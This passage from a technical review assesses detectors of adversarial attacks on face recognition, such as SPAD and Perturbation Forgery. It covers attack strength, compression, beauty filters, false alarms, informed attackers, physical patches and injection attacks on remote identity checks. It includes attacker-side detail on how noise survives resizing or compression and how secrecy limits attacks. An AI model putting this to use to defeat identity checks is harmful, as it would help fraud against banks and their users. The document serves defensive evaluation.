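One might argue that faint test attacks are not a concern because a detector that finds weak noise should easily find strong noise. Wang and colleagues tested this with plain XceptionNets, each trained on FGSM faces at one attack strength. The table shows the percentage of attacked faces that each network detected.

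| Trained at | Tested at 15/255 | 10/255 | 5/255 | 3/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15/255 | 100 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10/255 | 100 | 100 | 66.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5/255 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 54.3 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 3/255 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 26.6 |
| 2/255 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 54.1 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 52.9 |

Networks trained with noise of 3/255 or more caught nearly all attacks stronger than their training noise, but detection fell quickly for weaker attacks. For example, the network trained at 5/255 caught only about half of the attacks at 3/255.

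The variance of the differences between neighbouring pixels, used earlier to explain texture, roughly shows why a detector trained at one attack strength can miss a weaker attack. On smooth skin with a variance of 1, FGSM raises the variance to 51 at 5/255 and to 19 at 3/255. A network trained on clean faces and on faces attacked at 5/255 can put its boundary anywhere between 1 and 51. If the boundary is at the midpoint, 26, the network will miss the attack at 3/255. It will still detect noise stronger than 5/255, which raises the variance above 51.

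The last two rows do not follow this pattern. The network trained at 2/255 detected none of the attacks at its own strength but 99.9% of those at 10/255, so it apparently never learned its task and reacted only to very obvious noise. The network trained at 1/255 flagged about half of the faint attacks and almost none of the strong ones. The table omits clean faces, so this network may have flagged half of all faces with little or no noise. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to failed training at very small strengths. A developer who lowers the strength of the training noise to be safe could therefore get a detector that misses even strong attacks.

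These networks were trained on FGSM faces, so their results are only indirect evidence about SPAD. SPAD's random noise is weaker on average than FGSM noise with the same limit, which may help SPAD detect attacks below 5/255. The SPAD paper reports no test of SPAD itself at several attack strengths.

Perturbation Forgery reports a similar experiment on objects, using noise modelled on FGSM and testing against PGD. The table gives AUROC in percent.

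| Images | Trained at | Tested at 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 99.20 | 99.44 | 99.97 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 95.54 | 99.65 | 99.93 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 99.24 | 99.61 | 99.95 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet100 | 2/255 | 99.11 | 99.14 | 99.20 | 99.64 |
| ImageNet100 | 4/255 | 95.13 | 99.12 | 99.57 | 99.94 |
| ImageNet100 | Both | 99.10 | 99.07 | 99.68 | 99.94 |

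Here training at 2/255 worked, and training at both strengths barely reduced performance. The drop at 2/255 after training at 4/255 could be large in practice, although the team calls it minor. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99.12% means catching about 85% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while 95.13% means catching about 51%. This may partly explain why the two papers seem to disagree about weaker attacks, since Wang and colleagues counted detections at a fixed threshold.

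### Camera noise, compression and filters

Training on fainter noise could cause false alarms that these tests could not reveal, because ordinary photographs contain noise too. Uniform noise of up to five steps has a standard deviation of 2.9 steps, and a dim indoor photograph may contain sensor noise of about that size. If the sensor noise is independent at each pixel, it raises the variance of differences between neighbouring pixels by about as much as the uniform noise does. A detector trained to separate clean faces from faces with random noise could then flag the dim photograph.

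The papers on SPAD, FaceGuard, LiBRe and Perturbation Forgery report no tests of how camera noise, JPEG compression, beauty filters or different resizing methods change the scores of clean and attacked faces. The closest evidence comes from research on attacks and on other kinds of detector.

JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, including some of the noise that gradient-based attacks add. Guo and colleagues measured how much this weakens attacks. The table gives the percentage of BIM impersonation attempts that succeeded. Lower quality means stronger compression.

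| Photographs | Matcher | Uncompressed | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | MobileFace | 84.1 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 58.4 |
| CelebA-HQ | IR152 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 22.9 |
| LFW | MobileFace | 80.5 | 68.5 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
| LFW | IR152 | 34.7 | 28.5 | 24.6 | 16.4 |

Many attacks survive compression. At quality 75, a common setting, BIM kept between 82% and 92% of its original success. Compressing an attacked photograph would help the attacker if it weakened the detector faster than the attack, for example by removing the fine grain that the detector relies on but leaving enough smooth noise to fool the matcher. Guo and colleagues also designed an attack with smoother noise that survives compression better. Detectors trained only on fine noise tend to miss smooth noise.

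Compression could cause false positives as well. JPEG processes a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and strong compression makes the blocks visible. SPAD's block-wise noise also consists of faintly tinted blocks, so a heavily compressed clean face might resemble SPAD's training examples of attacks. Adding compressed photographs to the clean half of the training set could prevent this, but might make the network miss some smooth attacks.

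Cropping and resizing have a less predictable effect. Croft and colleagues tried seven face detectors, which crop faces differently. Attacks almost always succeeded when the attacker and the recognition system used the same detector, but the success rate fell to as low as 22% when they used different ones. The resizing method generally made little difference, except that MIM barely worked when the attacker used the crudest method.

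How the attacker made the noise determines whether resizing also hides it from a detector. Shrinking a face from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side turns every block of 16 pixels into one. If the noise moves each pixel up or down by five steps independently, averaging the block reduces the typical change to 1.25 steps. The variance of neighbouring differences on smooth skin then rises only from 1 to about 4. An attacker who anticipates the shrinking can move all 16 pixels in the same direction, which preserves the full five steps. Independent noise would be hard to detect after shrinking but would probably also fool few matchers, while the coordinated noise would still be visible to both networks.

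Beauty filters are a more common source of altered faces. *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition* (2021) notes that security applications increasingly use selfies, and reports that changes around the eyes had the biggest effect on face detection and recognition. SPAD places many of its colour patches in the same area.

In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) tested how a skin-smoothing filter affects detectors of deepfakes and morphs (photographs that blend two people's faces). They trained two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG19, for each task. The table compares results on unfiltered images with results on images filtered at the lightest setting, at the same threshold.

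| Task | Network | Real faces wrongly flagged (%) | Manipulated faces missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | AlexNet | 22.4 → 30.4 | 22.3 → 14.3 |
| Deepfakes | VGG19 | 30.2 → 23.0 | 30.1 → 42.7 |
| Morphs | AlexNet | 25.2 → 70.0 | 30.0 → 12.4 |
| Morphs | VGG19 | 18.1 → 90.0 | 20.0 → 0.0 |

The filter made both morph detectors flag most real faces. On deepfakes, it made AlexNet flag more images and VGG19 fewer, even though both had trained on the same images. The exact rates for morphs are uncertain. Every false-positive rate that Concas and colleagues report for morphs with the filter on is a multiple of ten percent, which suggests that they tested very few real faces. All four detectors also performed poorly without the filter.

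It is hard to predict from this how SPAD would respond. Smoothing removes fine grain, so the part of SPAD that detects noise could rate both clean and attacked faces as cleaner. But a filter that brightens the eyes or colours the lips leaves soft-edged patches much like those SPAD learns to flag, and ordinary makeup might too. Concas and colleagues suggest adding filtered images to the training data, which would be easy for a detector that already learns from altered copies of real faces. It would be harder to train SPAD to accept harmless soft patches of colour without making it miss makeup attacks.

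### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a small rise in false positives matters, because most people who use a face recognition system are honest. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. Perturbation Forgery performed about this well against gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10. Among a million images:

- 100 are attacks, of which the detector flags 98.
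- 999,900 are clean, of which it flags 9,999.

The detector flags 10,097 images in total, and only 98 of them, or about 1%, are attacks. In general, if π is the share of images that are attacks, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged images that are attacks is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Catching all 100 attacks would barely raise the share of flagged images that are attacks, which would still be about 1%. For that share to reach half, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. FaceGuard's false-positive rate of 0.31% on LFW would give a share of about 3%.

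The usual tests are too small to show that a detector meets such a standard. If a detector flags none of 1,000 clean faces, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a researcher would need about 30,000 clean faces with no false alarms, and those faces would have to resemble the photographs that users send.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are. The tests of SPAD and Perturbation Forgery use equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In such a test, 99% of the images flagged by the detector in the example would be attacks. Adding 9,999 clean images for every attack would reduce that to 1%, but the AUROC would stay the same because it compares images in pairs.

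AUROC also gives equal weight to mistakes with very different consequences. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 99%. The first scores 99% of attacks above every clean image and the other 1% below every clean image, so an operator can set a threshold that catches 99% of attacks with no false alarms. The second scores 1% of clean images above every attack and the rest below, so catching even one attack means a false-positive rate of at least 1%. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, at most about 1% of the images the second detector flags are attacks, compared with 100% for the first at that threshold.

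False alarms are less serious if the system simply asks for another photograph. If errors on the two photographs were independent, only one honest user in 10,000 would fail both checks, and about half of those who failed twice would be attackers. But the causes of false alarms often persist. Someone whose phone smooths every selfie, or whose camera is noisy in poor light, may fail both checks for the same reason.

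## Attackers who know the detector, physical attacks and systems in use

In most of the tests described so far, the attacks were made to fool a face matcher or an image classifier, without regard to the detector. The attacked images were also stored files that had not been printed or held up to a camera. Tests with attackers who know the detector, tests with stickers, glasses and masks, and laboratory evaluations of commercial identity checks are closer to real use.

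### Informed attackers

An informed attacker knows the detector and looks for an image that both fools the matcher and passes the detector. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, that researchers have broken many earlier defences by adapting attacks to them. LiBRe, the detector built into a face matcher, missed most attacks once they targeted it as well as the matcher.

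Wang and colleagues report no test of SPAD with an informed attacker. Their gradient-based attacks target only ArcFace.

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* includes a test against attackers who know the detector, but it is easy to confuse with another test in the same paper. The main results on ImageNet100 include three attacks labelled "adaptive", on which the detector scored above 99%. Other researchers designed these attacks to defeat defences in general. For these results, the attacker had access to the classifier but no knowledge of the detector, so the scores don't show how well the detector works against attackers who know it.

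The meaningful test used CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, at an attack strength of 4/255. The attacker had full access to both networks and gave equal weight to fooling each. Across five attacks, the AUROC ranged from 90.19% to 91.80%, averaging 90.92%. On PGD, it was 91.68%, compared with 99.65% when the attacker ignored the detector. The share of pairs in which a clean image scored above an attacked one therefore rose from 0.35% to 8.32%, a roughly 24-fold increase.

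The team describes the average as high and as evidence of robustness, but an operator might disagree. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 90.92% would catch about a third of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The team reports catching at least 97.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at that rate when the attackers ignored the detector.

This attack did not defeat the detector completely, but the paper does not report how many of the images still fooled the classifier. An attacker who tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector may achieve one at the expense of the other, and an image that passes the detector is harmless if the classifier still labels it correctly. The detector could therefore be more useful than its AUROC suggests, or less useful if most of the images that passed it also fooled the classifier.

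The team also tried only one balance between the two aims. A score against one informed attack is at best an upper limit on how well the detector would do against the most effective one, and Tramèr's proof implies that catching every attack would be about as hard as building a robust classifier. No other detector was tested this way, so the result does not show that Perturbation Forgery resists informed attackers better than SPAD does. It also cannot confirm the team's explanation that the training noise covers the noise of these attacks too.

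It is uncertain how far the result applies to faces. A 256 by 256 photograph has 64 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, which may make it easier for an attacker to achieve both aims at once. But impersonating a chosen person is harder than making a classifier give any wrong answer.

An operator could try to keep the detector secret. Tong and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps face recognition systems, using networks that identified 100 enrolled people. For most of the systems and attacks, hiding the network's design protected the system much more than hiding its training data. For example, a sticker attack on the network FaceNet succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the design, but 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data.

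SPAD's design is public and training it takes little compute, so an outsider could build a similar detector. The SPAD paper does not test whether images that evade the copy would also evade the original.

### Objects drawn onto stored photographs

Both SPAD and Perturbation Forgery scored well on stickers, glasses and masks with adversarial patterns. The table gives AUROC in percent. LID and SID are older detectors that need attack images for training.

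| Attack | LID | SID | SPAD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 51.0 | 61.5 | 99.8 | 99.99 |
| Glasses | 64.7 | 59.1 | 92.4 | 99.99 |
| Masks | 53.2 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 99.99 |

The first three columns come from Wang and colleagues, who used VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. The Perturbation Forgery team used LFW, so Perturbation Forgery's lead may partly reflect the different images. On glasses, where the gap is largest, SPAD would detect about 38% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate if its scores follow bell curves.

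These objects were almost certainly never worn. Both teams used existing photographs, so the objects had to be added by editing, though neither Wang and colleagues nor the main text of the Perturbation Forgery paper describes how. For the sticker and mask attacks, both papers cite Tong and colleagues, who describe theirs as a "digital representation of physical attacks". Their program draws stickers on the cheeks and forehead, covering about 20% of the image. For a mask, it bends a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells to the shape of the face and adds it to the picture.

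Tong and colleagues chose this approach because it is much faster than printing and photographing objects, and it suits their aim of measuring how easily a matcher can fail. It is less suitable for testing a detector. A drawn object can have a perfectly sharp edge, and it lacks the lighting and camera noise of the rest of the picture. Yermakov and colleagues found that some deepfake detectors react to pasting alone. When an object is worn, the same lens, sensor and compression affect both the object and the face. Wang and colleagues attribute SPAD's success to editing traces that are "more obvious" than those of makeup attacks, and a photograph of a worn object contains no editing traces.

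A detector might still recognise a strong printed pattern by its colours and texture. The drawn patterns could change a pixel value by up to 255 steps, 51 times the limit in SPAD's main tests, so a large part of their contrast could survive printing. Only a test with real objects would show how much of that contrast a detector can use.

Wang and colleagues also argue that their assumptions hold for these attacks because the objects alter areas of fine detail, but the scores do not fit this explanation well. SPAD detected the stickers best, yet if they followed the published design, they were on the cheeks and forehead, which are mostly smooth. It did worst on glasses, even though they sit around the eyes, where its training patches are concentrated. The object's texture may therefore matter more than its position.

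### Ordinary glasses and masks

A detector could also score well by treating every pair of glasses as an attack. Neither team states whether its clean images included people with ordinary glasses or masks. Some people in such large collections probably wear glasses, but masks are likely rare because both collections predate the COVID-19 pandemic.

Having a few glasses wearers among the clean images would barely help. Suppose 5% of the clean faces wear ordinary glasses, and a detector gives all glasses the same high score and all bare faces a low one. It ranks 95% of pairs correctly and ties on the other 5%. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is

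0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

This is higher than SPAD's score on glasses, but such a detector cannot tell adversarial glasses from ordinary ones, so it would stop every honest customer who wears glasses. A fair test would compare adversarial glasses only with ordinary glasses, and adversarial masks only with ordinary masks, including ones with bright patterns.

### Patches and printed shirts

Unseen physical attacks may be harder to detect than these scores suggest. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained detectors on clean photographs and photographs with one of ten adversarial patches. They used everyday scenes and objects, not faces, and also added the patches digitally. The best detector averaged about 99% accuracy when tested on the same patch it had trained on. On the nine patches it had not trained on, the best combination of network and classifier averaged 79.9%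 on one set of photographs and 76.9% on the other.

These detectors were each trained on a single patch, whereas SPAD trains on varied artificial perturbations, so their results do not predict SPAD's. They do show that a detector can perform almost perfectly on one visible patch and much worse on another. Kumar and Agarwal also conclude that adding random noise during training does not help with unseen patches and unseen noise. They cite a fall in accuracy from 85.26% to 79.81%, but after rounding, these figures match those they give for their standard detector on test images without and with noise. The fall may therefore come from the noise in the test images, so it remains unclear whether training with noise helps.

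Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in DOA, a defence that trains on substitutes. It retrains a recognition network on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. This protected one network, VGGFace, against glasses and stickers, with accuracy above 70% under those attacks. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained networks. On FaceNet, masks succeeded only 24% of the time, but glasses and stickers succeeded much more often. DOA strengthens the matcher instead of detecting attacks, but the results show that training on a physical substitute can generalise unevenly.

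*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,608 attack photographs of eight people wearing 100 T-shirts printed with faces. The attacker hides their own face so that the system reads the one on the shirt. The printed faces are not strictly adversarial, because the matcher correctly recognises the person in the print. The attack belongs to the wider class of presentation attacks, in which someone shows a false face to the camera. In earlier tests of two face recognition systems, about 99% of these attacks produced a match.

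The same earlier research tested five detection methods on the shirts. One was an anomaly detector trained only on features from genuine photographs, without attack data or artificial perturbations. The best of the five, a combination of methods, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that it missed about 12.5% of attacks at the threshold where it wrongly flagged the same share of genuine users. Ibsen and colleagues consider this comparable to how the best current methods perform on attacks that are new to them.

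Their own detector ignores texture and checks whether the lowest detected face is near the top of the detected person. This simple rule separated all the attacks from the genuine photographs, which is a strong result, but it is specific to faces worn on the body and assumes that only one person is in view. Its developers also knew the attack. The genuine set had only 152 photographs of 19 people, so even with no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2%.

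SPAD could not apply this rule because it receives only the cropped face. A system that keeps the whole picture can use evidence that the crop leaves out.

### How an altered image enters an identity check

Faint noise of 5/255 would probably not survive printing and photographing well, so an attacker normally has to submit the altered file itself. Some services accept uploaded photographs. Others require a live camera image, which the attacker has to replace before the system analyses it, a method called an injection attack.

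Remote identity checks are exposed to injection because the camera belongs to the user. A person opening a bank account typically photographs an identity document and then their face, and the provider's server compares the two. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, describes two main methods of attack, which are presenting the system with a false camera and replacing the genuine images on their way from the camera to the rest of the system.

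The draft recommends defending against both these routes and the injected image itself. Defences against the routes include detecting false cameras and using cryptography to protect images in transit. If they work, they stop an adversarial face regardless of how the attacker made it. Defences against the injected image include examining it and asking the user to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head. SPAD would be in this second group, as a form of what the draft calls artifact detection.

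Human checks add less protection against this attack than against others. An operator watching a video call may notice a badly made deepfake, but not a change of five steps in a pixel value.

Someone who can already inject images also has more obvious options than adversarial noise. To impersonate a victim, they need an image that matches the victim's face, and the draft notes that copying that face is the most straightforward way to get one. A stolen photograph or a deepfake already matches. Adversarial noise is more useful to someone who wants to avoid a match, for example with an earlier account under another name, or whose picture must also look like them to a human reviewer. This may be why standards focus more on deepfakes.

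### What standards and laboratories test

The draft lists replays, edited images, faces animated from another video, morphs, deepfakes and synthetic faces as examples of injected face images, but doesn't name adversarial noise. Its definition of a modified sample covers any alteration meant to impersonate someone or hide a person's characteristics, so a laboratory could include adversarial faces but isn't required to.

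It proposes three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Kinds of attack image | Injection methods | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | 2–3, or a self-assessment |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 |

At the two higher levels, the laboratory must include some attacks that are not listed in the document describing the threats the product should resist. This is closer to a test on unseen attacks than most academic experiments are, because an outside evaluator chooses the attacks after the product is finished.

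A product passes if it withstands every attack rated at or below its own level. The rating adds points for the time, expertise, inside information and equipment an attack requires. Suppose an expert who knows confidential details of a detector needs 15 working days to develop an attack, and an untrained person can then repeat it in a few hours. The attack gets 6 points for development time, 3 for the time to repeat it, 5 for expertise and 4 for inside information, for a total of 18. That counts as "basic", the draft's second-lowest rating, so a product would fail at the substantial level if the laboratory tried this attack and it worked.

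The draft is much less demanding about false alarms. It recommends that a product wrongly reject at most 15% of genuine attempts. At that limit, a service with 100,000 honest users a day would reject 15,000 of them. The laboratory has to run at least 300 genuine attempts. Even if all 300 succeed, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%, so a test of that size could not show that false alarms are rare enough for a large service.

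The international standard was still in development in July 2026, according to Biometric Update. The site's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. Until then, laboratories use a European specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), on which the international draft builds. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, had also added requirements for detecting injection.

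Governments are also expanding their requirements and tests. NIST added controls for injection attacks and forged media to its identity guidelines. In the European Union, providers of legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services have until the end of 2026 to test matcher performance and resistance to presentation and injection attacks (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

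Commercial products have begun to pass such evaluations. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, reports that ShareID gained certification under the European specification and two standards for presentation attacks. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that the supplier Idemia blocked every attack that the laboratory BixeLab tried. Complete products like these may stop an injected image by detecting the false camera before anything examines the face, so the results do not show that a product can recognise adversarial noise unless the laboratory included it among the attacks.

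### Evidence from deployment

The papers that introduced SPAD and Perturbation Forgery describe only the teams' own experiments on stored photographs. They report no deployment, trial with live users or independent audit. Two of SPAD's inventors worked at the software development centre of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, but the paper does not mention any use of the detector at the bank.
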